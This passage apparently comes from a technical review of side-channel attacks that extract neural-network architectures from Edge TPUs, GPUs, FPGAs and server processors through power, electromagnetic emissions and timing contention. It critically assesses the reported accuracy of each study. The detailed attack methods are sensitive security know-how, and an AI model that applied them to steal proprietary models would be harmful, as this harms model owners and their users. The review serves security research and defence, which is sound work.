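| EfficientDet-Lite0 | 242 | 0% | 726 hours (30 days) |

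The error in MobileNet V2 was to identify a fully connected layer with 965 nodes as having 963. The idealised array of 64 columns from the timing calculations shows how this kind of mistake can happen. Fifteen passes through the array cover 960 nodes, so layers with 963 and 965 nodes both need a sixteenth pass, and their traces should look almost the same.

ResNet-50 had the lowest accuracy, 99.4 per cent, which would fit one error in 171 hyperparameters or two in 342. Based on the layer types that Kurian and colleagues list, only four of the 18 networks have a fully connected layer, and the attack made at least one error on three of those four. They describe only the MobileNet V2 error, so the others may involve different settings. Still, the number of nodes in a fully connected layer is a likely weak point, because each candidate has hundreds of close neighbours.

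Kurian and colleagues also report that a misread layer did not disturb the search for later layers, but this can't be true of every error. A wrong node count affects no other layer if the fully connected layer comes last, as it usually does in image classifiers. But a wrong filter count early in the network would give every later template the wrong input, as the group showed with its two small networks. The group suggests watching for a drop in the correlation and then trying other candidates, but reports no test of this remedy.

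Of the three hours per layer, recording templates takes about 2 hours 45 minutes and matching them takes 15 minutes. At that rate, fully searching all 18 networks, which have 1,562 layers in total, would take one board about 195 days. Kurian and colleagues do not say whether they used several boards or reused templates from one network for another.

An attacker could work much faster by testing for fully connected layers last, since they make up nine-tenths of the candidates but are rare in modern image networks. Trying the other 528 candidates would take about 17 minutes per layer if every template takes equally long. A network of 242 layers, none of them fully connected, would then take about three days instead of 30. Kurian and colleagues propose similar shortcuts, such as testing likely layers first and not testing for pooling in the first layer.

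### What the accuracy figure covers

The 99.91 per cent applies only to the configuration. The attack recovers no weights, and the group did not train a replacement or compare its outputs with the victim's, so the figure does not measure how well a copy would work. With random weights, the recovered structure would classify images no better than chance. *No TPU Left Behind*, the same group's later work on the board, treats weight theft as a separate attack by someone who already knows the hyperparameters.

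Public accounts blurred this distinction. NC State announced that the technique could "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy", and quoted Aydin Aysu, the senior researcher, as saying that the team had recreated the functional model or a very close surrogate. SciTechDaily republished the claim. PYMNTS's *AI Signal Vulnerability May Invite Model Theft* added that the attack supposedly needs no direct access to the system, although the attacker in the paper has the board on a bench and a probe over the chip. Kurian herself told Gizmodo that ChatGPT consists of billions of parameters, which are "kind of the secret", but this attack does not recover a model's parameters.

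The figure is also a generous measure of how well the attack recovers a configuration, because it gives easy hyperparameters the same weight as hard ones. The stride, for example, has only two possible values and is 1 in most layers of most networks. By a stricter measure, the attack recovered every setting correctly in 14 of 18 networks, or 78 per cent.

### Settings missing from the list

The list of candidates does not fit the tested networks. It includes only filter counts that are powers of two, but the standard MobileNet V2 has layers with 24, 96, 160 and 320 filters. The smallest kernel on the list is 2×2, but MobileNet V1 alternates depthwise layers with 1×1 convolutions, which make up nearly half of its layers, and each block of ResNet-50 has two 1×1 convolutions. Inception V3 also uses non-square kernels, such as 1×7. Kurian and colleagues nevertheless report perfect recovery of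 MobileNet V1 and Inception V3, and a single wrong setting in MobileNet V2.

They do not explain how they handled these layers. They write that the method can accommodate any configuration, so the experiments probably used a longer list than the published one. In that case, the figures of 5,528 candidates and three hours per layer are too low for these networks. If an attacker allowed every multiple of 8 up to 2,048 as a filter count and added 1×1 kernels, there would be 14,336 candidate convolutions instead of 432, and a full search would take ten to eleven hours per layer.

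A longer list would also make the task harder. Doubling the number of filters often changes the trace a lot, but on the idealised array a layer with 24 filters takes exactly as long as one with 32. To tell them apart, the attacker has to rely on smaller differences, such as how much data the chip moves. Kurian and colleagues do not break down accuracy by setting, which would show how well the attack separates such layers.

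It is also unclear how an attacker would identify the activation function from a trace, since an accelerator can apply ReLU and ReLU6 in the same dedicated circuit and in the same number of cycles. The group reports no separate test of this setting. An attacker could often guess it, because the layers of a network tend to share one activation function.

The attack recovers the network as the Edge TPU runs it, which can differ from the network the developer trained. Kurian and colleagues left out batch normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers and makes training easier, because the chip does not support it. The chip also does not support hard-swish, an activation function in MobileNet V3, and the compiled version appears to use ReLU6 instead. Anyone who wants to train a copy has to decide where such parts belong.

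### Networks with branches

In 17 of the 18 networks, the layers do not form a simple chain. An add layer takes two sets of feature maps of the same size and adds them value by value. A concatenate layer places sets of maps one after another. Both layers leave a distinctive pattern in the trace, so the attacker can tell where branches meet. The attacker also knows that one input comes from the layer that ran immediately before, but the other could come from any earlier layer. When Kurian and colleagues connected an add layer first to layer 1 and then to layer 3 of a small network, they could not tell the two traces apart.

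To find the missing input of an add layer, they set the weights and biases of selected layers to zero and recorded the network again. In their example, layer 4 was the known input, and layers 1, 2 and 3 were the possible second inputs. They zeroed layer 4 along with one candidate at a time. The add layer's signal weakened most when they zeroed layer 1, which identified layer 1 as the second input. They had to zero layer 4 too, because its output would otherwise have kept the adding circuits switching. When both inputs are zero, the chip only adds zeros, and few of its transistors switch.

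This was a favourable case, because zeroing layer 1 might have pointed to the wrong source if the second input had come from layer 3. Layer 1 also feeds the layers after it, so zeroing it would have left layer 3 with little more than bias values to process, and that might have weakened the add layer's signal too.

Access is a bigger problem, because Kurian and colleagues changed weights in their own test network. For a victim's network, they suggest carefully chosen inputs or fault injection, which disturbs a chip so that it computes wrong values, but they say that using either on a real target is outside the scope of their work. An attacker who could edit the weights in the victim's model file could probably read the network's structure there too.

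Zeroing does not help with concatenate layers. They copy values without doing any arithmetic, and the group found no change in the trace when the values were zeros. The attacker therefore has to guess the second input from knowledge of common designs. For the tests on the 18 networks, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker guesses the inputs of all add and concatenate layers correctly. The 99.91 per cent figure therefore excludes errors in how the branches connect, which could have occurred in every network except MobileNet V1.

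An attacker could narrow the guess because the two inputs of an add layer must have the same shape, which rules out many earlier layers, and because designers tend to repeat the same pattern of shortcuts throughout a network. Kurian and colleagues also argue that a wrong guess does not harm the recovery of later layers, since the trace of the layer after an add layer stayed the same whichever input they used. This makes sense for add layers, because every possible input has the same shape. But concatenation can join sets with different numbers of maps, so a wrong guess may give the next layer an input of the wrong size. That could spoil the search, but it could also reveal the mistake if no candidate matches well.

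### Google's involvement and the hardware on sale

Kurian and colleagues say they disclosed the vulnerability to Google. They thank six Google employees for feedback, and a Google research grant paid for part of the work. Gizmodo reports that the researchers worked directly with the company to help determine how vulnerable its chips were. None of these sources describes a fix. The paper proposes countermeasures such as dummy operations, but the group did not test them. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed users' input images from the same chip's emissions, so the weakness extends beyond the network's structure.

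The development board used in the experiments was still on sale in March 2026, for $129.99 on Coral's *Dev Board* page. Coral promises an end-of-life notice before sales stop, and the page showed none at that time. NXP, which makes the board's main processor, also listed it in early 2026 on its *Coral Dev Board TPU* page, along with a long list of countries to which NXP does not ship. The retailer Botland had marked the version with 1 GB of memory as discontinued by April 2024 in its *Google Coral Dev Board* listing.

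Coral also sells the chip without the development board, on a small module that manufacturers solder into their own products. The VisionAI smart camera, for example, contains a Coral accelerator. An attacker with such a camera could buy a development board to record the templates, but the camera has a different circuit board and casing, and Kurian and colleagues did not test whether templates recorded on one device work on the other.

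## Trained classifiers that read power and electromagnetic traces

The Edge TPU attacker records the victim's network first and then spends days running candidate layers. In offline profiling, the attacker does most of the work beforehand, by recording many networks of known structure and training a neural network to recognise layers in the recordings. The attack then needs only a short recording of the victim and little further computation, which suits an attacker who is near the machine briefly and has no control over it.

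### Recording and labelling the training data

The attacker needs full control of a chip of the same type as the victim's, or a similar one. They run hundreds or thousands of networks on it and record a trace of each. Some networks are variants of well-known designs, and others have randomly chosen layers. Their weights don't matter much, as with the templates for the Edge TPU.

Every moment of every trace also needs a label naming the layer that is running. Deep-learning software includes profiling tools that log when each operation starts and ends, so the attacker can produce the labels automatically. But the log and the sensor use different clocks. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Columbia University) ran a short burst of intense computation before each inference and used the resulting sharp spike in the trace to line up the two records.

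The attacker then trains a sequence model, a neural network that assigns a layer type to each sample of a trace using the samples before and after it. This context helps classify short, ambiguous stretches. For example, a brief dip after a convolution is more likely to be an activation function than another convolution. Consecutive samples with the same label form one layer, so the labels also divide the trace into layers. Other models then estimate each layer's settings from its part of the trace.

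### Configurations absent from the training data

A sequence model labels a trace piece by piece, so it can reconstruct a network that was not in its training data if the individual layers resemble ones that were. The network can have more layers than the training networks, or have its layers in a different order.

A classifier cannot identify a setting that was absent from its training data. If it has learned only the kernel sizes 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 and the victim network uses 4×4, it still returns one of those three.

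For settings with a wide range, such as the number of filters, attackers usually train a regression model, which outputs a number instead of choosing from a list. A model trained on layers with 64 and 128 filters can return 96. Regression works well only if the trace changes with the setting. On the idealised array from the timing calculations, for example, running time alone would not distinguish 96 filters from 128.

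Xiao and colleagues write that ModelSpy, their long-range attack on GPUs, has difficulty with layer types and settings missing from its training data, such as even-sized kernels. The attacker can record traces from more networks and retrain it, but has to guess which types and settings are missing.

### Earlier attacks on NVDLA and on GPUs

In *AI Attacks AI* (2023), Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay attacked NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. They put its smallest version on an FPGA board and measured the board's power consumption while Linux ran in the background. This version processes up to eight filters at a time, so a layer with 20 filters runs in batches of 8, 8 and 4, which appear one after another in the power trace. Three batches mean 17 to 24 filters, and because each active filter adds to the power consumption, the level during the last batch gives the exact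 number. The duration of each batch reveals the kernel size.

The group recorded traces of 28 small networks and trained four classifiers. It tested them on 100 traces of the first convolution and pooling layers in LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. The classifiers for kernel size and for the number of filters running in parallel were always right. The classifier for the size of the pooling window was right 99 per cent of the time. The one that distinguished maximum from average pooling was right 95 per cent of the time, although the traces of the two kinds look the same to the eye.

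The classifier for parallel filters chose between only three values, although the chip can run any number from one to eight, so its accuracy does not cover the full range. The published list of 28 networks includes only maximum pooling, so it is unclear where the examples of average pooling came from. Gupta and colleagues also count stride, padding and the number of layers as recoverable, but they base this on visible differences between traces, not on trained classifiers.

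The Columbia group had already applied a sequence model to much larger networks. The group held a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and trained the model on 500 networks. On an NVIDIA Titan V, the model labelled 96.8 per cent of the samples correctly, but three-quarters of all samples were convolutions, so labelling everything as convolution would have scored 75 per cent. The model did much worse on short operations and recognised only about half of the samples from sigmoid activations. It recovered the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks.

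The group's estimates for the settings of convolutional layers were 96 to 97 per cent accurate, but they did not always fit together. One layer might appear to produce 63 feature maps and the next to receive 65. The group corrected such conflicts with integer programming, a method for finding the best set of whole numbers that obeys given rules. It minimised

Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²,

where xᵢ* is the first estimate of a setting, xᵢ is its corrected value, and the sum runs over all settings of all layers. In the example, the best correction is 64 for both layers, which gives a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas changing only one of them would give 4.

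The rules require each layer's output to match the next layer's input, the first layer to match the known input size, and every convolution to satisfy the output-size formula. Solving for the stride as well would make the problem much harder, because the formula divides by it. The group therefore kept its first estimate of the stride, which is nearly always 1 or 2 and easy to predict. It also required kernel sizes to be odd, so the method can never return a 2×2 or 4×4 kernel. The corrected network could always run, but the correction can't detect an error that leaves all the sizes consistent.

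The same group tested the model with the victim's GPU left out of the training data. The model labelled 61.3 per cent of samples correctly on the GTX 960, the oldest of six cards. On one version of the GTX 1080 it reached 93.9 per cent, but the training data included two other versions of that card.

In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues picked up emissions from the memory clock of a GPU several metres away, and recorded a usable trace at two metres through an office wall. They identified layers by the shape of the trace. A convolution's trace, for example, starts with strong oscillations and ends with a gap.

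Liang and colleagues inferred a layer's settings from the length of its segment, considering only common values such as 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 kernels, strides of 1 and 2, and filter counts from 32 to 512 in powers of two. Even among these values, different settings can require the same number of multiplications. A layer with 256 filters and stride 2, for example, needs as many as one with 64 filters and stride 1.

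### Folding parameters of FPGA accelerators

On an FPGA, the designer chooses the circuit as well as the network. In a dataflow accelerator, each layer has its own part of the circuit, and all the layers work at the same time on different inputs. Google's TPU, by contrast, runs every layer on the same array of multipliers. FINN is a software framework that generates dataflow accelerators from trained networks.

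Folding parameters set how much of a layer's work happens in parallel. A layer with 16 filters could have 16 processing elements, one for each filter. To save space on the chip, the designer can build fewer elements and reuse them. Eight elements would need two rounds, and one element would need 16. A related parameter sets how many input values each element handles at once.

Folding doesn't change what the network computes, so the folding parameters are not part of the network's configuration. An attacker who wants the weights still has to know these parameters, because they determine which multiplications run at the same time and so overlap in the trace. The attacker also has to know how many bits the accelerator uses for each number.

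Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, recovered both the number of parallel processing elements (the parallelism) and the number of bits per number. They built eight versions of an accelerator for the same five-layer network, which reads handwritten digits, combining a parallelism of 1, 2, 4 or 8 with 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. The attacker measured changes in power consumption with a sensor circuit placed on the same FPGA. The average of 800 traces shows a pattern that repeats more often as parallelism increases, but noise hides the differences from the eye in a single trace.

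The group recorded 800 traces of each version, 6,400 in total, and kept a fifth for testing. Principal component analysis reduced each trace from about 129,000 samples to 40 numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all the samples, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between traces as possible. Two random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on the answer, then determined the folding and the number of bits.

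From a single trace, the attack identified the folding correctly 99.7 per cent of the time and the number of bits 93.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the number of bits was lowest, at 82.7 per cent, for the 4-bit version without parallelism. Averaging four traces raised overall accuracy to 99.96 per cent. The four traces had different random inputs, so the attacker does not need to make the victim repeat a calculation. After the traces were recorded, the attack took 0.42 seconds to process one trace and 0.79 seconds to process four.

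With the same kind of classifier, an older method of extracting features took 111.5 seconds for a single trace. Its overall accuracy was 95.7 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent for the new method, so the new method is mostly an improvement in speed.

The attacker in this experiment knows the network, the framework and the eight possible versions. Every layer also has the same folding. If a designer chose the folding separately for each of the five layers, there would be 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 800 traces per combination, the attacker would have to record 819,200 traces, before considering the number of bits. Lomet and colleagues accept that recovering unknown parameters may take additional effort.

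### How memory activity changes a GPU's emissions

ModelSpy extends the profiling approach to complete networks at a distance. Parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock and voltage regulators, constantly emit radio waves. When a network runs, its memory accesses change the strength of these waves, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its signal to carry sound. Xiao and colleagues describe the effect with a simplified formula:

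s_EM(t) = s_carrier(t) × s_DNN(t)

Here s_carrier is the GPU's constant emission, s_DNN is a signal that rises and falls with the network's memory activity, and s_EM is the wave that reaches the antenna. If s_DNN doubles, the wave becomes twice as strong but keeps its frequency. An attacker who tracks the wave's strength over time and ignores its fast oscillation gets an approximate record of memory activity.

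To check this, the group compared a GPU's emissions with the GPU's own log of its memory traffic. Both stepped up and down at the same times, but they differed in small details because arithmetic and other activity on the chip also affect the emissions.

ModelSpy's attacker learns much less than Hua, Zhang and Suh's attacker, who saw the address of every read and write. The radio signal gives only the overall level of activity, so the attacker has to use training examples to work out how that level relates to the layer's settings.

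The same layer can also produce different traces, because GPU software has several ways to compute a convolution and usually uses the one predicted to be fastest. In a 12-layer network the group recorded, layers 5 to 8 used a method based on Fourier transforms and the other convolutions used matrix multiplication, and the traces of the two methods look different. The training data must include such variants, which is one reason the attack needs so many examples.

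### Training mostly without an antenna

Radio recordings are slow to collect and label because the receiver is not synchronised with the GPU. Memory traces are easier to obtain because, on a machine the attacker controls, NVIDIA's profiling software records memory reads and writes together with the layer that causes them, and a script can run thousands of networks without supervision. The group therefore trained its model on memory traces first and then adjusted it with a smaller number of radio recordings. The victim's machine does not need to run the profiling software.

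The group created 2,820 network designs with between 2 and 152 layers, including random networks and variants of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the language model BERT. It used 2,300 designs for the memory traces, 260 for training on emissions and 260 for testing. It ran each design ten times on each of five consumer GPUs, for a total of 141,000 inference trials, of which 115,000 produced memory traces and 26,000 produced radio recordings. The group used 13,000 of the trials, less than a tenth, to test the attack.

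The model has three stages. First, a transformer processes a shortened version of the whole trace, so it can use context from the entire network, whereas the Columbia group's model was limited to a window of 128 samples. The second stage assigns a layer type to each time step. In the third, 11 small estimators, some classifiers and some regression models, predict the layer's settings at each time step, and the most frequent prediction within a layer becomes the result.

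Training on memory traces raised the share of time steps the model labelled correctly from 92.5 to 97.6 per cent, removing about two-thirds of the errors. Accuracy for hyperparameters rose from 86.2 to about 94 per cent.

### Accuracy on new networks

The main test took place one metre from the victim's computer and used networks absent from the training data. ModelSpy averaged 97.6 per cent for layer segmentation and 94.0 per cent for hyperparameters. Hyperparameter accuracy exceeded 89.6 per cent for convolutional and transformer layers, but was 84.2 per cent for fully connected layers and 78.3 per cent for LSTM layers. LSTM layers, an older design for processing sequences, run as many short operations, which leave less distinctive traces.

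As in the Columbia experiment, the segmentation figure counts time steps, so long layers affect it more than short ones. The edit distance, divided by the true number of layers, gives every layer equal weight. ModelSpy's average was 0.14, or about 14 corrections per 100 layers.

| Network family | Corrections per 100 layers |
|---|---|
| AlexNet variants | 4.6 |
| VGG variants | 7.9 |
| BERT variants | 9.3 |
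| ResNet-50 variants | 15 |
| ResNet-101 variants | 20 |

The attack on the Edge TPU, which used a probe directly over the chip, had an error rate of 0.584 per cent on ResNet-50. This rate counts errors in hyperparameters instead of layers, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

A hyperparameter accuracy of 94 per cent leaves many networks with at least one mistake. If errors were independent, an attacker would recover every setting of a network with 20 hyperparameters only 29 per cent of the time, and of one with 50 less than 5 per cent of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult networks, so the true shares may be higher. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many networks they recovered completely, but they report that using the recovered designs made adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) more effective against the victim.

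The ModelSpy group also retrained the Columbia group's method on ModelSpy's radio recordings. That method scored 87.1 per cent on segmentation, 10.5 percentage points below ModelSpy, and needed 49 corrections per 100 layers. Unlike ModelSpy, it was not trained on memory traces. ModelSpy scored 92.5 per cent without that training, so about half of its advantage comes from the additional data and the rest from its design.

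The group split one collection of networks at random into training and test sets. The test networks were therefore new to ModelSpy, but a VGG variant among them could closely resemble one in the training set. The results show that ModelSpy can handle new combinations of familiar layers, but a company's unusual in-house design would be a harder test. Some software fuses operations, such as a convolution and the ReLU after it. The group added labels for these fused operations and reports only a small loss of accuracy.

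The networks each processed between 64 and 784 inputs at once, yet an average recording lasted 0.12 seconds. A GPU that handles one image at a time would leave a much shorter trace, and the group did not report results for that case.

### Distance, walls, software and other GPUs

The group tested the harder conditions on one GPU, the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 networks per test. Hyperparameter accuracy started at 88.4 per cent in these tests, below the 94.0 per cent average across all five GPUs.

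| Condition | Layer segmentation | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| No wall or added interference | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Five metres away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Seven metres away | 42.3% | not stated |
| Behind a wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind a glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
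| Trained on both, tested on TensorFlow | 95.0% | 91.5% |

Walls had little effect on ModelSpy, but the attack eventually failed as distance increased. At seven metres, labelling every time step as convolution might do better than ModelSpy on many image networks. Xiao and colleagues put the working range at six metres. They also say the attack worked at more than ten metres in a preliminary experiment with a larger antenna, but give no accuracy for it.

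Changing the software reduced the classifier's accuracy more than measuring through a wall did. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common neural network libraries, carry out the same layer in different ways, so a classifier trained on traces from one often misclassifies traces from the other. Training on both removed most of these errors. An attacker can do this cheaply because both libraries are free, but would lack suitable training data for a company that runs its own inference software.

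The GPU matters about as much. When the group trained on one card and tested on another of the same generation, segmentation accuracy averaged 91.6 per cent for NVIDIA's 30 series and 85.5 per cent for the 40 series. Across generations, the average fell to 70.5 per cent, with 60.3 per cent for the worst pairing. Hyperparameter accuracy across generations averaged about 68 per cent. An attacker does not need to know the victim's GPU, but has a much better chance after identifying it and buying the same card.

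The group varied these conditions one at a time. An attacker with a receiver in an office corridor could face several at once, such as a wall, a distance of four metres, a Wi-Fi access point and an unknown GPU. The reported figures don't show how accurate the attack would be under those combined conditions.

### Large language models

ModelSpy's test networks included variants of BERT, a transformer language model from 2018 that is very small by current standards. Xiao and colleagues argue that the method extends naturally to ChatGPT and Llama, because these also consist of attention and feed-forward layers.

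For these models, the paper shows only example traces, with no reconstructed structure or accuracy figures. The trace labelled ChatGPT presumably comes from a related model that anyone can download, since OpenAI does not release the models behind the service. The traces have a repeating pattern, as expected from a stack of similar layers. To recover the configuration, an attacker would also have to count the layers correctly and estimate the hidden size and number of attention heads.

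The five GPUs in the experiments have between 8 and 16 GB of memory, too little for the largest language models, which companies divide among many data-centre GPUs. Each GPU then handles only part of the work, and its emissions mix with those of its neighbours. The group suggests using several antennas to separate the signals, but leaves this to future work.

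## Attackers who share the chip or the machine

A co-located attacker runs a program that repeats a simple task, such as reading its own data, and times each repetition. The task takes longer when the victim's network is using the same cache, memory connection or circuit, and the list of delays is the trace.

### How neighbours share hardware

Accelerators are expensive and a single network rarely uses one fully, so operators let several users share them. What one user can learn about another depends on which parts of the chip or machine they share.

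| Form of sharing | How it works | What neighbours have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The GPU runs one program briefly, then switches to the next | The whole chip, mostly at different moments |
| Concurrent processes | NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on one GPU at once | Caches, memory and often the same computing units |
| Hardware partitions | NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits a data-centre GPU into parts with their own computing units, memory and cache | Some smaller circuits and often the driver software |
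| Separate GPUs in one server | Each user has a whole GPU | The server's main memory, sometimes links between GPUs |
| Several circuits on one FPGA | Each user loads a circuit into part of the chip | The chip's power supply |
| One hosted model | Many customers send requests to the same running network | The network itself |

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes renting out separate GPUs in one server as ordinary cloud practice. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a cloud arrangement in which each customer gets a MIG partition inside a container, a packaged program that shares the operating system and GPU driver with its neighbours. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs give each customer a separate driver, but they are not available on machines with Arm processors. Plain time-slicing,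 without containers or virtual GPUs, is typical of shared workstations and research servers, where the users are usually colleagues.

Most people use large language models through a hosted service, which doesn't let them run programs on the provider's hardware. Their requests compete with other customers', so response times may reveal how busy the service is. But to use the channels below, an attacker would have to get a program onto the machine that runs the model.

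### Caches, energy counters and matrix units on ordinary processors

Cache Telepathy, the 2020 attack on server processors, exploited how software computes a convolution. The software usually converts the layer into a multiplication of two large matrices and passes them to a standard mathematics library. The 3×3 layer on large maps from the timing examples becomes a 64 × 576 matrix (one row per filter, one column per weight in a filter) multiplied by a 576 × 3,136 matrix (one column per output position).

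The library cuts large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache and loops over them, so the number of passes depends on the size of the matrix. If it handles 256 columns at a time, it needs 13 passes for a matrix with 3,136 columns. An attacker who counts 13 passes knows the matrix has between 3,073 and 3,328 columns. If the output maps are square, they must be 56 or 57 values wide. The attacker can also count the convolutional and fully connected layers from the number of matrix multiplications.

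The attacker counts the passes by watching the library's code in the cache. In Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a piece of code from the cache, waits briefly and times how long it takes to read back. A fast read means the victim used that code during the wait. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache and then checks what the victim has pushed out. Mohammadi and colleagues list these two techniques as the usual ways to recover a network's architecture from a processor's cache.

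Flush+Reload works only if both programs use the same physical copy of the library. Programs on one operating system often do, but those in separate virtual machines normally don't unless the host merges identical memory pages. Prime+Probe needs only a shared cache. Some systems still allow both kinds of sharing. *MoEcho* (2025), for example, describes an attack that combines contention for the processor's caches with a neural-network library shared by attacker and victim.

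MoEcho targets mixture-of-experts models, language models in which some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The attacker measures contention for the caches to learn how much work each expert receives. To learn the order in which the experts run, the attacker pushes each expert's memory pages out of main memory, waits for the victim's network to run, and then times how long the pages take to reload. A quick reload means the network has used that expert. Both measurements reveal something about the user's text, because the text determines which experts are used. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes how to turn a record of these choices back into text, but in its experiments the attacker already has the record. Neither attack is designed to recover the network's structure.

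DeepTheft (2024) recovered network architectures from the power consumption of an ordinary processor, without a physical probe. Many processors keep a running total of the energy they have used, which monitoring software can read. A program that reads this total repeatedly and subtracts each reading from the next gets a coarse power trace. Since late 2020, Linux has by default allowed only administrators to read this total on Intel processors, so an ordinary user can mount this kind of attack only where the operator has reopened access, perhaps to measure energy use.

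Recent Intel server processors also contain a small accelerator for matrix multiplication, called AMX, whose running time depends partly on the numbers it multiplies. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) uses this to find which weights are zero, without special privileges or physical access. The attack took 50 minutes for the weights attached to 64 inputs. At that rate, a layer with 1,000 inputs would take about 13 hours. This partial information about the weights is useful only to someone who already knows the layer's dimensions.

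*GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits the way AMX powers down when idle to save energy. An instruction that arrives while the unit is powered down takes longer, so an attacker who times their own AMX instructions can tell whether the victim has used the unit recently. The attack uses this to infer properties of a network's training data, such as whether it included a particular record.

### Time-slicing on a GPU

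Leaky DNN (2020) measured the delays when a GPU switches between an attacker's program and a victim's. The attacker's program has to wait while the victim's runs, and the switch itself adds delay. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, these delays revealed details of the victim network's architecture and its layer dimensions.

GPUs still use time-slicing, but some measurements have become harder to make. NVIDIA's chips have performance counters that record events such as memory accesses, and Song and colleagues note that, by default, only administrators can read these counters. A program can still time its own work with the GPU's clock.

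*TEXAS*, Motta's 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, uses only this clock. The attacker runs two spy programs, one after the other, alongside the victim's network. The first fetches data through the texture units, circuits designed to apply images to surfaces in 3D graphics. The second copies data from the GPU's main memory to the small memory beside its computing units, along a path that NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Both read from scattered addresses so that the caches rarely help, and both slow down when the victim's network moves a lot of data.

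Motta collected five million timings with each spy program for each workload. A classifier then examined windows of 256 consecutive timings from each program. It first subtracted each window's average and scaled the values to a standard spread, so that only the pattern of delays mattered.

The experiment's 30 "models" are 25 neural networks and five cryptocurrency-mining algorithms. Motta tested all 30 on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card, and nine of the networks on an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070. A first classifier identified the general category of the workload, and others then chose between families or individual models within it. The results are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. An F1 score combines the share of a classifier's predictions for a class that were correct with the share of that class's examples that it identified.

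| What the classifier had to decide | RTX 4070 | RTX 3050 | RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General category (five on the RTX 4070, four on the others) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Family of transformer | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| DenseNet or MobileNet (convolutional networks) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| GRU or LSTM (networks for sequences) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Which of five Gemma models | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
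| Which of four DeepSeek and Qwen models | 0.74 | not tested | not tested |
| Which of three DenseNets | 0.63 | not tested | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 or the smaller tiny-sd | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

A score of 0.63 is weak for the two image generators on the RTX 4070, because guessing between two equally common models would score about 0.5. The same score is more informative for the three DenseNets, where guessing would score about 0.33.

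The scores within a category also apply only when the attacker has already identified the category, and sometimes the family. To name a Gemma model, the attacker must make three correct decisions. If the F1 scores were success rates and the errors were independent, the attacker would succeed about 69 per cent of the time (0.94 × 0.89 × 0.82). Motta did not test a classifier that chooses among all 25 networks at once.

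Some of the test data were also very similar to the training data. Motta trained on the first four-fifths of each recording and validated on the rest, and reports the 0.94 for category and 0.89 for transformer family as validation scores. A real victim would run the network in a new session, perhaps with different background activity. Motta set aside recordings from separate runs for a final test, but does not give separate scores for them in these two cases.

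Most of the information about the category came from the texture units. They gave an F1 score of 0.93 alone, compared with 0.70 for the copying path. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.94, but that test included image generators as a fifth category, so the comparison isn't exact.

The victim and spy programs ran without MPS, and Motta did not test the attack with it. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) gives some reason to expect that it would work. Under MPS, Han and Talbot used contention inside a computing unit to send messages between two cooperating programs, at 20 million bits per second on an older V100 and 44 million on an H100. But a program that deliberately creates contention is much easier to detect than a network doing its normal work, and they did not try to recover a network's structure.

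### Naming a known network and reconstructing an unknown one

An attacker can fingerprint the victim's network by comparing its trace with traces of known networks and picking the closest, or reconstruct it by working out the layers and their settings from the trace. Most of the recent attacks that use a co-located program to learn a network's design use fingerprinting, because it needs far less information.

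Identifying one of 25 networks takes less than 5 bits of information. The Edge TPU attack had 5,528 candidates for each layer, so specifying a 28-layer network takes about 348 bits. A fingerprint can also come from anything that differs consistently between networks, such as the total amount of memory traffic or the way the software loads the weights, and the attacker doesn't have to explain the difference or find the boundaries between layers.

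An attacker who correctly identifies a public network, such as DenseNet-121, can look up its entire configuration, including every kernel size and filter count, without the small errors that accumulate in a reconstruction. Fingerprinting is therefore a serious threat to products built on public designs. It is much less useful against a design that exists only inside one company, because Motta's classifier, like the trained classifiers described earlier, would probably assign an unfamiliar workload to one of the types it was trained on.

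Motta also tried a limited form of reconstruction, training a model to estimate the number of convolutional layers in a network. The model was tested on DenseNet-121, which was not in the training data, although the larger DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 were. DenseNet-121 has 120 convolutional layers. Average estimates ranged from about 80 to 107, depending on the images the network was processing and whether it was training or performing inference, and the mean error was 27.9 layers. A similar model for pooling layers was off by 1.6 on average when the correct number was five.

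These estimates could separate a shallow network from a deep one, but they are far too inaccurate for an attacker to build a copy from them. They also omit kernel sizes, filter counts and the order of the layers, all of which the Edge TPU attack recovered. Motta presents the estimates as a proof of concept.

### Partitions and separate GPUs

Giving each user a partition or a separate GPU removes much of the contention that TEXAS relies on. Attackers have responded by looking for parts of the machine that users still share.

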